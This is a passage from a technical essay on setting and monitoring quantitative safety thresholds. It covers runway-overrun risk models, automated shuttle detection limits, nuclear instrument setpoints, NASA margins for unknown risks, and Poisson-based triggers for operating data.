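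Each cause contributes its own probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of the barriers on its path. Adding the paths gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far, and multiplying by the failure probability of the braking gives the probability of an overrun:

P(overrun) = (controller path + markings path) × P(braking fails).

The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently, or if each probability already takes account of the earlier failures.

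Denney and Pai put the probability of obscured markings at 0.05 per taxi operation. The backup that should then disengage the vision system fails with probability 0.25. Their later results imply approximate values for the rest: other safeguards on the markings path fail 30 percent of the time, the controller path adds 0.00025, and emergency braking fails 0.4 percent of the time. Together these give

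(0.00025 + 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.25) × 0.004 = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵,

which agrees with the paper's baseline.

The diagram shows the dark, wet scenario, for which Denney and Pai allow 1 overrun in 100,000 operations. The baseline exceeds this limit of 10⁻⁵ by 60 percent before anything has gone wrong. They assume for their example that the baseline meets the target, and the risk category they give it, "low", is too broad to show the excess.

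To find out how good the backup would have to be, we can replace its failure probability with an unknown q and set the result equal to the limit:

(0.00025 + 0.05 × 0.3 × q) × 0.004 = 10⁻⁵, so q = 0.15.

The backup may therefore fail in at most 15 percent of cases. Engineers could instead leave the backup unchanged and improve the emergency braking, which would then have to fail no more than 0.25 percent of the time.

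### A barrier threshold taken from tests

Denney and Pai instead base the backup's threshold on its 8 failures in 32 flight tests. They describe the success probability with a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each value is given those results. Its average is 0.75 and its standard deviation is about 0.075. Adding the two gives 0.8254, and they treat any success probability from there up to 1 as at least as good as the test average. They derive the indicator of at most 2 failures in 10 operations from this range.

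The last step does not quite work, because 8 successes in 10 operations is only 0.80, and reaching 0.8254 would take 9. The indicator would also raise a false alarm in about 47 percent of ten-operation windows, because a backup that works 75 percent of the time, as the baseline assumes, will fail three or more times that often by chance. Allowing only one failure would be consistent with the 0.8254 but would raise false alarms in about 76 percent of windows.

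The indicator is also too lenient for the scenario's target. A backup that failed 20 percent of the time would match the permitted 2 in 10, but the overrun probability would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, still above the limit. Because the threshold has no link to the target, it can be too strict for the aircraft's current backup and still too lenient to ensure that the target is met.

### Updating the risk from operating data

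The paper is more convincing on what to do with the counts once they are collected. In its example, the operator lets the aircraft deviate further before the vision system disengages, to get more use out of the runway. Denney and Pai call such gradual loosening of safeguards practical drift. It is hard to notice because usually no accident follows at first. They insist that the operator keep counting failures against the original requirement, because otherwise relaxing the rule would also remove the failures from the record.

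Suppose the operator then counts 4 failures in 10 operations. With this type of distribution, a Bayesian update just adds the new counts to the old ones. The backup now has 30 successes in 42 trials, so its estimated success probability falls from 0.75 to 0.714. The estimate for obscured markings rises from 10 in 200 operations to 14 in 210. Entering both estimates in the bow tie gives a new overrun probability. The risk ratio is this probability divided by the approved baseline.

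The operator then also relaxes the emergency braking, which now works only 96 percent of the time. The table shows how both changes affect the overrun probability.

| | Overrun probability per operation | Ratio to baseline | Ratio to the scenario's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1.6 |
| Vision backup relaxed | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.49 | 2.4 |
| Braking relaxed as well | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 | 24 |

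Denney and Pai give the last risk ratio as about 10, but that is the increase since the previous step. They define the ratio relative to the approved baseline, which makes it 15.

The risk ratio shows changes that are too small to alter a broad risk category. After the first change, the overrun is 49 percent more likely but still in the "low" category, and it becomes "medium" only after the second. The operator can see the ratio rise without waiting for an aircraft to leave the runway, and Denney and Pai suggest fitting a trend line to it. However, a ratio of 1 only means that the risk is the same as at approval, so if the baseline risk was too high, as it was here, the ratio will not show it.

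The update is also inconsistent about how often the aircraft needed the backup. Denney and Pai count 6 successes for the backup in those 10 operations, but they assume that the markings were obscured in only 4. Either the aircraft needed the backup 4 times and it failed every time, or it worked 6 times and the markings were obscured in all 10 operations. Either correction would raise the first risk ratio, to roughly 1.7 or 2.1. The exposure for a barrier should be the number of times the system needed it, which is often harder to record than the number of trips.

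Denney and Pai leave the procedure for allocating targets and deriving indicators to future work. They also defer combining the scenarios into one figure for the whole system. Herd and Heinemann suggest combining the risk calculation with their own method of tracking belief in each claim. Operators would then know more about their confidence, but they would still need a way to derive the barrier's threshold from the target.

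### When two metrics share a budget

The aircraft could have met its limit with a better backup or with better brakes. The shuttle operator has a similar choice, because the risk depends on the missed detections and the emergency stop together. If m is the number of missed detections per million km and q is the failure probability of the emergency stop, the shuttles stay within the pedestrian budget as long as

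m × q ≤ 0.2.

| Missed detections per million km | Emergency stop fails | Share of pedestrian budget used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 80% |
| 4 | 5% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 500% |

An operator who wants a separate limit for each metric could set limits of 20 missed detections and a 1 percent failure rate. These limits are safe because the shuttles use the whole budget when both metrics are at their limits. But 4 missed detections with a 4 percent failure rate would count as a breach, even though that combination is within the budget.

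A limit calculated with the other metric held at its predicted value is correct as long as that other metric does not move. With the emergency stop failing 1 percent of the time, the limit on missed detections is 20. With 4 missed detections, the limit on stop failures is 5 percent. If both metrics reach these limits, the pedestrian risk is five times its budget and twice the target for the entire shuttle, but neither indicator is in breach.

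Metrics that add together cause the same problem. Yu and colleagues count missed and false detections in one sum, because a vehicle can crash after missing a real object or after braking for an imaginary one. Letting each type of error use the whole budget would permit twice the risk. Splitting the budget equally would be safe, but would reject a system with very few missed detections and slightly more false ones than their half allows.

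The exact solution is to monitor the combined risk. Every month the shuttle operator could multiply the current estimates for m and q and compare the product with 0.2. But the fleet provides very little evidence about q. With four missed detections a month and a 1 percent failure rate, the emergency stop would fail about once in two years, so the operator would have to estimate q mostly from tests with dummies on a closed track. A combined figure also makes it less clear which team should act.

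For the shuttles, separate limits are probably the better choice. The operator keeps the limit of 20 missed detections, treats the 1 percent failure rate as a separate claim to be checked with regular track tests, and accepts that separate limits are sometimes stricter than necessary. If the tests show that the emergency stop has become worse, the operator must recalculate the limit on missed detections.

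### How often perception may fail

All these limits depend on how many errors end without harm. An automated vehicle's perception system, which detects its surroundings, can be allowed to fail far more often than the vehicle is allowed to crash, because most errors happen when nothing dangerous is nearby. Engineers sometimes assume the same limit must apply to both, which is much too strict. Estimates of how much more often the system may fail vary enormously.

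In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculate the accident rate by multiplying the rate of dangerous perception errors by the probability that the vehicle is in a traffic situation where such an error causes a collision. They estimate this probability from drone recordings of German motorways, counting a situation as dangerous if the car in front was braking or a collision was less than five seconds away. Averaged over three speed ranges, vehicles were in such situations about 20 percent of the time. For a target of one severe accident per 100,000 hours, about the human rate, the perception system may therefore miss a vehicle five times as often, or once in 20,000 hours.

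*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) uses similar motorway data but a more detailed model, in which a vehicle moves at random between normal driving, a hazard it has detected, a hazard it has overlooked, and an accident. Hazards arise about 197 times an hour. When the vehicle overlooked 1 hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving was almost 2 percent. At 5 in 10,000 it was about 8 percent, or roughly one accident per 100,000 hours. If that were the limit on accidents, the vehicle could overlook a hazard about every ten hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

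For almost the same target, one model allows five misses per accident and the other allows 10,000, mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens after a miss. Oboril and colleagues assume that every severe miss in a dangerous situation leads to a collision. In the model by Popov and colleagues, the vehicle usually detects the hazard a moment later, and only about 1 overlooked hazard in 10,000 ends in an accident. The second assumption is more realistic in principle, since a detector that misses a car in one video frame often finds it in the next. But Popov and colleagues had no data for the 1 in 10,000 figure and had to choose a plausible range. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the permitted number of misses would be ten times lower.

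The two models also count different things. Oboril and colleagues count every video frame in which the detector misses a vehicle, so a miss that lasts 500 frames counts 500 times. In their test on 1.4 hours of recordings, a simple research detector made 3 severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. Counting frames gave an estimate of one severe collision about every 25 minutes, while counting misses would give one about every 2.3 hours. A comparison with the limit is meaningful only if the operator counts events the same way as the model behind it.

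*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models slow and fast driving, both at junctions and between them. When the vehicle overlooked 1 hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours was about 0.1 percent. In the 2022 model, the same miss probability led to an accident in more than 30 percent of cases. The two results do not contradict each other, because the roads and several assumptions differ, but a limit on missed hazards taken from one model would be badly wrong in the other.

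In both models, the response to a detected hazard appears to need much tighter limits than detection does. In the 2022 model, a one-in-a-million chance of an accident after each correctly detected hazard was enough to make an accident within 9,100 hours more than 80 percent likely. Solving for the human-level target gives a limit of about 1 in 20 million. The limit is this tight because the vehicle must respond to all 197 hazards an hour, whereas it overlooks only a few. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, give perception the entire budget and treat planning errors as negligible, because they argue that developers can verify planning thoroughly in simulation. If even a very rare planning fault went undetected, their limits for perception would be too loose.

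### When risk barely responds to the metric

When a model is too complex to solve on paper, engineers can vary one metric and recalculate the risk for each value. Popov and colleagues recommend this method for finding the upper bound beyond which accidents become unacceptably likely. US nuclear regulators also found thresholds by varying a risk model. The results can also show which metrics have little effect on the risk.

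False alarms were one of these in the 2022 model. Even when 1 percent of the vehicle's perceptions were false alarms, the accident probability did not visibly change. A limit for such a metric would be so high that the vehicle might never reach it. For example, if the shuttles' injury budget allowed a false alarm every 2 km, passengers would stop using the shuttles long before false alarms exceeded that limit.

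The operator can then treat false alarms as a matter of comfort and find another metric for the injury claim. Frequent false alarms may still tempt engineers to make the detector less sensitive, but the limit on missed detections already covers that danger. Alternatively, the safety case can state the range in which the metric had no noticeable effect, and the operator can check now and then that the metric is still in that range. Popov and colleagues argue that a rough estimate is good enough for such metrics, which leaves more time for measuring the important ones.

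Sometimes, though, the risk barely changes with an indicator because of how the engineers built the model. Popov and colleagues also found that making the vehicle overlook a hazard for ten times as long made no visible difference to the risk. But they had given each overlooked hazard a fixed probability of ending in an accident, regardless of the delay, so the delay could hardly have mattered. On a real motorway, a car that notices a stationary vehicle after three seconds is surely in more danger than one that notices it after half a second. A developer who dropped the delay as an indicator because of this result would lose a useful warning.

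## Leaving margin for what the argument does not know

The limit of 20 missed detections per million km is correct only if the numbers behind it are correct. If the emergency stop fails 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 100, the shuttles use up their pedestrian budget at 10 missed detections per million km, and an operator who waited for 20 would allow twice the intended risk. The operator therefore sets the invalidation level below the limit, by a margin that depends on what may be wrong in the safety case.

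### Four kinds of uncertainty

A margin allows for gaps in what the engineers know, not for chance variation, which can give a fleet three missed detections one month and six the next. Four kinds of gap matter for a threshold.

| What is uncertain | Example from the shuttles | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| The values in the risk model | The emergency stop may fail more often than 1 time in 100 | Upper bounds |
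| The structure of the model | Low sun may blind the main detector and the emergency stop together | A conservative bound on doubt |
| Hazards that nobody listed | A wheelchair ramp may trap a foot | A reserve or margin sized from past projects |
| The measurement | Staff reviewing the recordings may overlook some missed detections | The setpoint method |

Upper bounds suit the values in the argument, because tests can show how far off an estimate might be, but they help little with the argument's structure. For example, a thousand tests of the emergency stop under cloud would give a very tight bound for those conditions but no information about low sun. An unlisted hazard has no estimate to bound, so engineers have to look at how much risk similar projects overlooked. Measurement errors are usually the easiest to study because engineers can check one instrument against a better one.

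### Replacing estimates with upper bounds

To use upper bounds, engineers replace each estimate in the risk calculation with the worst value the evidence reasonably allows, then recalculate the limit.

Suppose the shuttle's emergency stop failed 6 times in 600 track tests. The best estimate is 0.01, but the true figure could be higher. With a failure probability of 0.02, we would expect 12 failures in 600 tests, and 6 or fewer would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The operator can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the true figure is no higher than 0.02. Using this in place of 0.01 gives

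4 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.02 × 0.2) = 10⁻⁵ missed detections per km,

or 10 per million km. This is the operator's invalidation level. The 1-in-5 chance of a serious injury stays as it was, because in this invented example the operator had already chosen a cautious figure for it.

More testing can shrink the margin. If the operator ran 2,400 tests and the stop failed in 24 of them, the best estimate would still be 0.01, but the upper bound would fall to about 0.014 and the invalidation level would rise to about 14. The operator can compare the cost of 1,800 extra tests with the benefit of a less restrictive level.

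We can also put an upper bound on the failure rate of a barrier that has never failed in testing. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of a system that survives 4,602 demands in a row. We can then be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, because a worse system would have had at most about a 1 percent chance of such a run. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the testers notice every failure. If either assumption is wrong, the confidence is lower than 99 percent, and we cannot work out how much lower from the test results.

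### The setpoint method

Nuclear power stations have long had to allow for measurement errors. For example, a reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument shows that the pressure has reached a value called the trip setpoint. If the instrument reads too low, the shutdown comes too late. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers the choice of setpoints in Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). The guide endorses a standard from the International Society of Automation (ISA), *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018).

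Engineers using this method work down from the danger in three steps:

1. They start from the safety limit, a value of the pressure that the plant must never exceed.
2. They find the analytical limit, the pressure at which their accident analysis assumes that the shutdown begins. It is below the safety limit because the pressure may continue to rise while the shutdown takes effect.
3. They subtract the total uncertainty of the instrument from the analytical limit to get the highest acceptable trip setpoint.

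If low values are the dangerous ones, as with the level of cooling water, they add the uncertainty instead.

How engineers combine errors into a total uncertainty depends on the type of error. Independent random errors partly cancel out, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root. Errors with a common cause can all go the same way, so engineers add those first and then treat the sum as a single random error. If an error always pushes the reading in one direction, they add its full value to the total.

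NuScale Power's *NuScale Instrument Setpoint Methodology Technical Report* (2017) has a small worked example, with errors in percent of the instrument's range. There are three independent errors of 1 percent and two related ones of 1.5 and 2 percent. Another error of 2.5 percent does not follow the usual bell curve, so it counts in full, as does one that makes the instrument read 4 percent too low. The reading may therefore be too low by as much as

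√(1² + 1² + 1² + (1.5 + 2)²) + 2.5 + 4 = 10.4 percent.

If the analytical limit were at 80 percent of the range, a margin of 10.4 percent would put the trip setpoint no higher than 69.6 percent. Adding every error in full would increase the margin to 13 percent and lower the setpoint to 67 percent. More than half of the 10.4 percent comes from the two errors that count in full, so an engineer who wants a smaller margin should probably reduce those before the random ones.

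The ISA standard requires the estimate for each random error to cover 95 percent of cases with 95 percent confidence. When there is too little data for that, engineers choose a value they believe the error cannot exceed and write down why.

Instruments also drift between calibrations. The NRC describes a discussion about a pressure sensor whose manufacturer allows for a drift of 0.25 percent every six months, but which the plant recalibrates only every 24 months. The total drift over 24 months is 1 percent if it always goes the same way, but the square-root rule gives 0.5 percent if each six-month period is independent of the others. The margin for drift therefore depends on an assumption that engineers can only check by looking at old calibration records.

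The standard exists because plants used to leave too little margin. In the 1970s, they reported many setpoints that had drifted outside their permitted limits. ISA says the most common reason was insufficient margin, and that some plants had set the trip point exactly at the limit. NuScale Power says operators sometimes did this to keep as much room as possible for normal operation.

To be cautious, engineers should assume that an instrument's error may be large when they set the margin, but use a small estimate when they test whether the instrument still works properly, because a generous tolerance would hide a fault. An operator that uses one figure for both purposes will get one of them wrong. The NRC guide quotes a footnote in the standard that distinguishes the two uses.

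For the shuttles, the instrument is the second sensor or the staff who find the missed detections. If an audit showed that they find only 80 percent of the misses, a true rate of 10 per million km would be recorded as 8. NuScale Power's rule is to correct the reading for errors of known size and direction and leave those errors out of the margin. Under that rule, the operator would divide the count by 0.8 and need a margin only for the uncertainty in the 80 percent. The rest of the shuttle example assumes that the operator finds every missed detection, so the invalidation level remains 10.

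### Doubt about the whole argument

The calculations so far assume that the engineers' reasoning is sound. Experts may be unsure of this, as British regulators found in the early 1990s with the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence for this was strong enough. A review then found that the plant would be safe enough with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, partly because it could rely more on a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests supported it.

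Bishop and colleagues noticed that engineers in these discussions who were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 felt able to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. The paper shows when this informal argument is justified.

Let y be the claimed failure probability and x the doubt, meaning the probability that the claim is false. The most pessimistic view consistent with these two numbers is that the system fails with a probability of exactly y if the claim is true and fails every time if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

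(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With 1 percent doubt about a claim of 1 in 10,000, x is 0.01 and y is 0.0001, so the bound is about 0.0101. This is about a hundred times the claimed value, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. Strengthening the claim to 1 in 1,000,000 with the same doubt would only reduce the bound to 0.010001, while halving the doubt would roughly halve it. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure, the engineers would need to be 99.91 percent confident in the claim of 1 in 10,000.

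Few people can honestly claim such confidence in complex software, and Bishop and colleagues conclude that the bound is too conservative to be useful by itself. It becomes much more useful once the system has worked without failure for a while. The table shows their results for a claimed failure probability of 0.0005.

| Demands without a failure | Bound with 90% initial confidence | Bound with 99% initial confidence |
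|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

The bound falls quickly because one success rules out a system that always fails, and ten successes make very high failure rates unlikely. But it never falls below 0.0005, because the engineers have stated no belief about how much better than the claim the system might be. If they also think there is an even chance that the software has no faults, 50 successful demands lower the bound to 0.00032 at 99 percent initial confidence.

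Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make the worst case more believable. They replace the assumption that a system with a false claim always fails with the highest failure probability that an assessor finds credible. In their example, engineers are 99 percent confident that an accident happens at most once in a billion demands, and certain that it happens at most once in a thousand. The bound is then

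0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is still 10,000 times the claimed value. The paper mentions the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which a carefully checked safety claim turned out to be badly wrong. It recommends that companies and regulators study how often such claims have failed, and by how much, because the bound depends on those two figures.

We can try both versions on the emergency stop. The tests left 5 percent doubt that it fails at most 2 percent of the time. With the original formula its failure probability could be as high as 0.069, and the limit would be fewer than 3 missed detections per million km. But this allows for an emergency stop that never works, and the operator has watched it work 594 times. A more sensible worry is that the track tests do not resemble real streets. If there is a 5 percent chance of that, and the stop would then fail 1 time in 10, its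 average failure probability is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0145.

This is below the 0.02 the operator already uses, so the existing margin also covers this doubt. If the operator thought there was a 20 percent chance that the tests were unrepresentative, the average would be 0.028 and the invalidation level would have to drop to about 7.

### NASA's margins for unknown risks

None of these methods helps much with hazards that nobody has thought of. NASA looks at how wrong earlier risk estimates were. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) separates the known risk, which engineers calculate by listing accident scenarios and adding up their probabilities, from the risk that this calculation leaves out or understates.

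Engineers underestimated the causes of both Space Shuttle disasters. They knew before the Challenger accident that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that insulating foam could damage the spacecraft. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin et al., 2011) later used a detailed risk model to calculate how dangerous the earlier flights had been. It put the probability of losing the crew on the first flight at about 1 in 12. A 1982 estimate had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, although a 1983 estimate was much closer, at about 1 in 35.

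Benjamin and colleagues then excluded what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to estimate the risk that a thorough analysis could have found at the time. Just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times that estimate. By the 87th flight, it was about three times the estimate.

They found similar ratios elsewhere:

- Across 19 families of rockets, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 percent of all launches.
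- The early failure rate of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets was about ten times what known risks explained. For the American Atlas it was about three times. For Delta, which reused a proven design, there was hardly any difference.
- Nuclear power stations worldwide had three core meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. A major American study in 1975 had predicted one in 20,000.

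They use this to derive a margin ratio r, the unknown and underestimated risk divided by the known risk. If the total risk must stay below a threshold T, the known risk must stay below T ÷ (1 + r). The table summarises the ratios they suggest and adds the share of the risk target each leaves for known risks.

| Type of system | Margin ratio | Share left for known risks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | 0 | 100% |
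| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | about 1 | 50% |
| New, with some of the pressures below but not all | about 2 | 33% |
| New technology, significant time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | about 4 | 20% |
| New technology, extreme time pressure, and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | up to 9 | 10% |

The evidence for these numbers is suggestive but thin. Three meltdowns are too few for a precise rate, and the 1975 study was about American reactors, but two of the accidents happened elsewhere. The Space Shuttle ratio depends on a judgement about what engineers could have known in 1986. Comparing early rocket launches with later ones also mixes unknown risks with the ordinary faults of a new design. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*,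 point out that risk models typically describe a mature rocket whose early faults engineers have already removed. A model of an immature rocket might predict much of the difference. Still, nearly all the errors are in the same direction, which would be surprising if risk estimates were as likely to be too high as too low.

The margin can shrink as operating experience with a system grows. In the rocket data, the probability of losing the vehicle halved about every 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this to engineers fixing each problem as soon as a failure revealed it. Operators who keep a fleet running after incidents without correcting the causes should not expect the same improvement.

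Changes to the system can also bring new unknown risks. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the Space Shuttle's fuel tank. Much more debris then hit the spacecraft, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. An operator that has reduced its margin after years of good service should therefore consider restoring part of it after a major software update.

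### Keeping the margin apart from the reserve

The shuttle operator's 20 percent reserve already covers unidentified hazards. If the operator also divided the limit on missed detections by five because of NASA's data, it would be allowing for those hazards twice.

The simplest way to avoid this is to list the uncertainties and assign each to one allowance. For the shuttles, the margin on missed detections covers only mistakes about pedestrian collisions, such as an emergency stop that is worse than it seemed. NASA's category of unknown and underestimated risks includes these mistakes as well as unidentified hazards, so an operator that uses NASA's ratios has to separate the two. The foam strike that destroyed Columbia would count against the margin, because engineers had identified the hazard but misjudged it.

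Nuclear engineers have a similar rule. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012) explains that the analytical limit normally includes no allowance for instrument error, because that allowance is added in the next step, when the setpoint is chosen. If the accident analysts had already included one, the people choosing the setpoint would unknowingly add it again.

It also helps to decide who is responsible for each allowance. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes a scheme in which NASA subtracts the margin for unknown risks from its safety threshold and gives the contractor the stricter limit that remains. The contractor has to show only that the known risks are within this limit, while NASA has to justify the margin. When a new accident scenario is discovered, its risk is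 added to the known risks, and the contractor must still keep the total within the limit.

Avoiding double counting can also reveal that an allowance is too small. A 20 percent reserve is enough only if unidentified hazards cause at most a quarter as much harm as the known ones, a margin ratio of 0.25. This is well below the ratio of 1 that Benjamin and colleagues suggest even for a new system with familiar technology. Two differences may justify some of the gap: their ratio also includes underestimated risks, which the shuttle operator covers separately, and a slow vehicle on city streets has much in common with an ordinary bus. But the operator should be able to explain why its shuttles are so much better understood than a new rocket. If it could not, and adopted the typical ratio of 4, the reserve would grow to 80 percent of the target. The budget for pedestrian collisions would shrink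 to a quarter of its present size, and the invalidation level would fall from 10 to 2.5 missed detections per million km.

### How much margin is enough

An invalidation level of 2.5 missed detections per million km would be useless as a threshold, because the safety case predicts 4. The shuttles would breach it in their first month while working as their designers expected. A limit can easily fall below the predicted rate when several teams each add a reasonable margin. Suppose one team doubles the assumed failure probability of the emergency stop, another raises the assumed chance of serious injury from 20 to 30 percent, and a third divides the result by five for unknown risks. Together, these changes lower the limit from 20 to 1.3, making it fifteen times stricter without anyone having decided that it should be.

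The true values are unlikely to all be as bad as their upper bounds. If three independent estimates each have a 5 percent chance of being worse than their bounds, there is only a 1 in 8,000 chance that all three are. The square-root rule from the setpoint method can help account for this. Because these uncertainties multiply, engineers apply the rule to their logarithms. A factor of 2 for the emergency stop and a factor of 1.5 for injuries then combine to about 2.2 instead of 3, which raises the limit from about 7 to about 9. The rule is valid only if the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale. Low sun could both disable the emergency stop and make the collisions faster, in which case the operator should multiply the factors in full.

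If the invalidation level is still below the predicted rate after this, the evidence doesn't yet support the claim at the predicted performance, and the operator should not reduce the margin just to make the shuttles pass. If the margin is large because the operator knows too little, more tests may help. Otherwise the operator can improve the emergency stop, slow the shuttles down or start with a smaller service. Dezfuli and colleagues allow a smaller margin when the organisation has changed something that reduces unknown risks, such as its management or design approach, but the reduction needs its own justification.

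No formula gives the right confidence level. The nuclear industry's 95 percent is a convention, and a 1-in-20 chance that a bound is wrong may be too high if an error could kill hundreds of people. For a single barrier on a slow vehicle, 95 percent seems sensible, particularly if the operator will notice in its regular track tests that the barrier is getting worse.

### The case against large margins

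Margins have drawbacks, and some of them reduce safety. A reactor that shuts down because of a false reading goes through an unnecessary disturbance. *Comment on FR Doc # 2020-17763*, an anonymous submission on a draft of the NRC's guide, mentions NuScale's complaint that overly strict statistics could make such shutdowns more likely. If a transit company grounds safe shuttles, some passengers will travel by car, which may be more dangerous. Staff who see many breaches when nothing is wrong may also stop taking breaches seriously.

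Another objection is that margins mix facts with preferences. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell argues that a risk analysis should be independent of the decision maker's preferences, which belong to the later decision. If engineers put a pessimistic number into the model without saying so, managers cannot tell how dangerous the system is and may spend money on the wrong hazard. For example, if the pedestrian estimate included a hidden fivefold margin and the door estimate had none, pedestrian collisions could look like the bigger problem even if the doors injured more people.

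This is a good reason to keep margins visible, but not to omit them. The shuttle operator can record a best estimate of 0.01, an upper bound of 0.02, a limit value of 20 and an invalidation level of 10. Managers can then compare hazards using the best estimates and decide how cautious to be.

Leaving no margin assumes that unknown and underestimated risks are negligible. NASA's record gives little support for this. Benjamin and colleagues observe that engineers routinely hold reserves for cost, schedule and weight, yet space and nuclear programmes have not required any for the calculated probability of an accident. The Space Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same organisation to predict accidents better than it predicted its spending.

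The objections are strongest against a margin that stays large after the evidence has improved. Early in a system's life, when few people are exposed and little data exists, a large margin has relatively minor drawbacks and protects against the errors that have been most common. As the evidence improves, the operator should have to justify keeping the margin large.

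## Allowing for chance in the counts

The shuttle operator has set an invalidation level of 10 missed detections per million km, but it can observe only counts, not the true rate. By chance, a fleet with a true rate of 4 may record 8 missed detections in a month, and a fleet with a true rate of 10 may record only 6. The operator therefore needs a trigger, which is the number of events within a stated exposure at which it will act. It also needs to know how often that trigger will produce a false alarm or miss a rate that is too high.

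### From a rate to a count

If missed detections happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected count is m, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. At the predicted rate, m is 4 for a month of 1 million km. The fleet will record exactly 4 missed detections in only about one month in five, but between 1 and 8 in 96 percent of months. A month with 8 is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

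Track tests of the emergency stop have a fixed number of attempts, so their failures follow a binomial distribution. With n attempts that each fail with probability p,

P(k) = n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

Suppose the operator runs 100 tests a month and investigates after 3 or more failures. If the stop fails 1 time in 100, as estimated, the operator will investigate needlessly in 8 percent of months. If it fails 1 time in 50, the upper bound used to set the invalidation level, the operator will investigate in only 32 percent of months. When attempts are many and failures rare, the binomial and Poisson distributions give almost the same probabilities, so the Poisson formula also works for misses among thousands of encounters with pedestrians.

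The assumption that missed detections are independent is doubtful, because low sun might hide several pedestrians in one afternoon. If missed detections always came in pairs, a healthy fleet would reach 10 in 5 percent of months instead of 0.8 percent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, handle such clusters by giving the system a separate failure probability for the moment after a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that later work on this approach found that even slight dependence can change the conclusions considerably. The operator can reduce the problem by counting each episode of glare once, if it also recalculates the limit for episodes.

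### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fire when the system is healthy or fail to fire when it is unsafe. The table shows how often two possible triggers would fire at three true rates.

| Trigger | Rate of 4 (predicted) | Rate of 10 (invalidation level) | Rate of 20 (limit value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more in 1 million km | 0.8% | 54% | 99.5% |
| 30 or more in 4 million km | 0.1% | 96% | over 99.9% |

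A monthly trigger set at the invalidation level of 10 per million km would miss a fleet exactly at that level in almost half of all months. Lowering the trigger to 8 would catch it in 78 percent of months, but would cause false alarms in 5 percent. With a fixed exposure, the operator can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Denney and Pai's window of ten taxi operations has the same weakness, but more severely.

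More exposure reduces both errors, because chance variation grows more slowly than the count. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean, so it is half the mean when the mean is 4 and a quarter of the mean when the mean is 16.

The trigger responds more slowly with the longer window. If the rate rises to 10 at the start of a window, the fleet needs about three months to reach 30 missed detections. If it rises halfway through, the window combines two good months with two bad ones, and the trigger has only a 38 percent chance of firing before the window ends. The delay matters most in a sudden collapse. At a rate of 40, the fleet would reach 10 missed detections in about a week and 30 in about three weeks.

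The monthly trigger has a 54 percent chance of catching a fleet at the invalidation level in any one month, and a 96 percent chance of catching it at least once in the four months it takes to drive 4 million km. The longer window has the same 96 percent chance. But the monthly trigger raises more false alarms, because a healthy fleet would set it off in 3 percent of four-month periods, compared with 0.1 percent for the longer window.

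### Why counting injuries takes too long

Serious injuries are so rare that even a long window contains almost none. If the true rate is r per km, the probability of no injury in n km is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so after n km without an injury, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 ÷ n. Engineers often call this the rule of three. Betschinske and colleagues give the general form in ISO 21448, in which the required distance is −ln(α) ÷ r, where α is the accepted probability that a system exactly at the limit passes by chance.

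The budget for pedestrian collisions is 4 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per km, so confirming it would take

3 ÷ (4 × 10⁻⁸) = 75 million km

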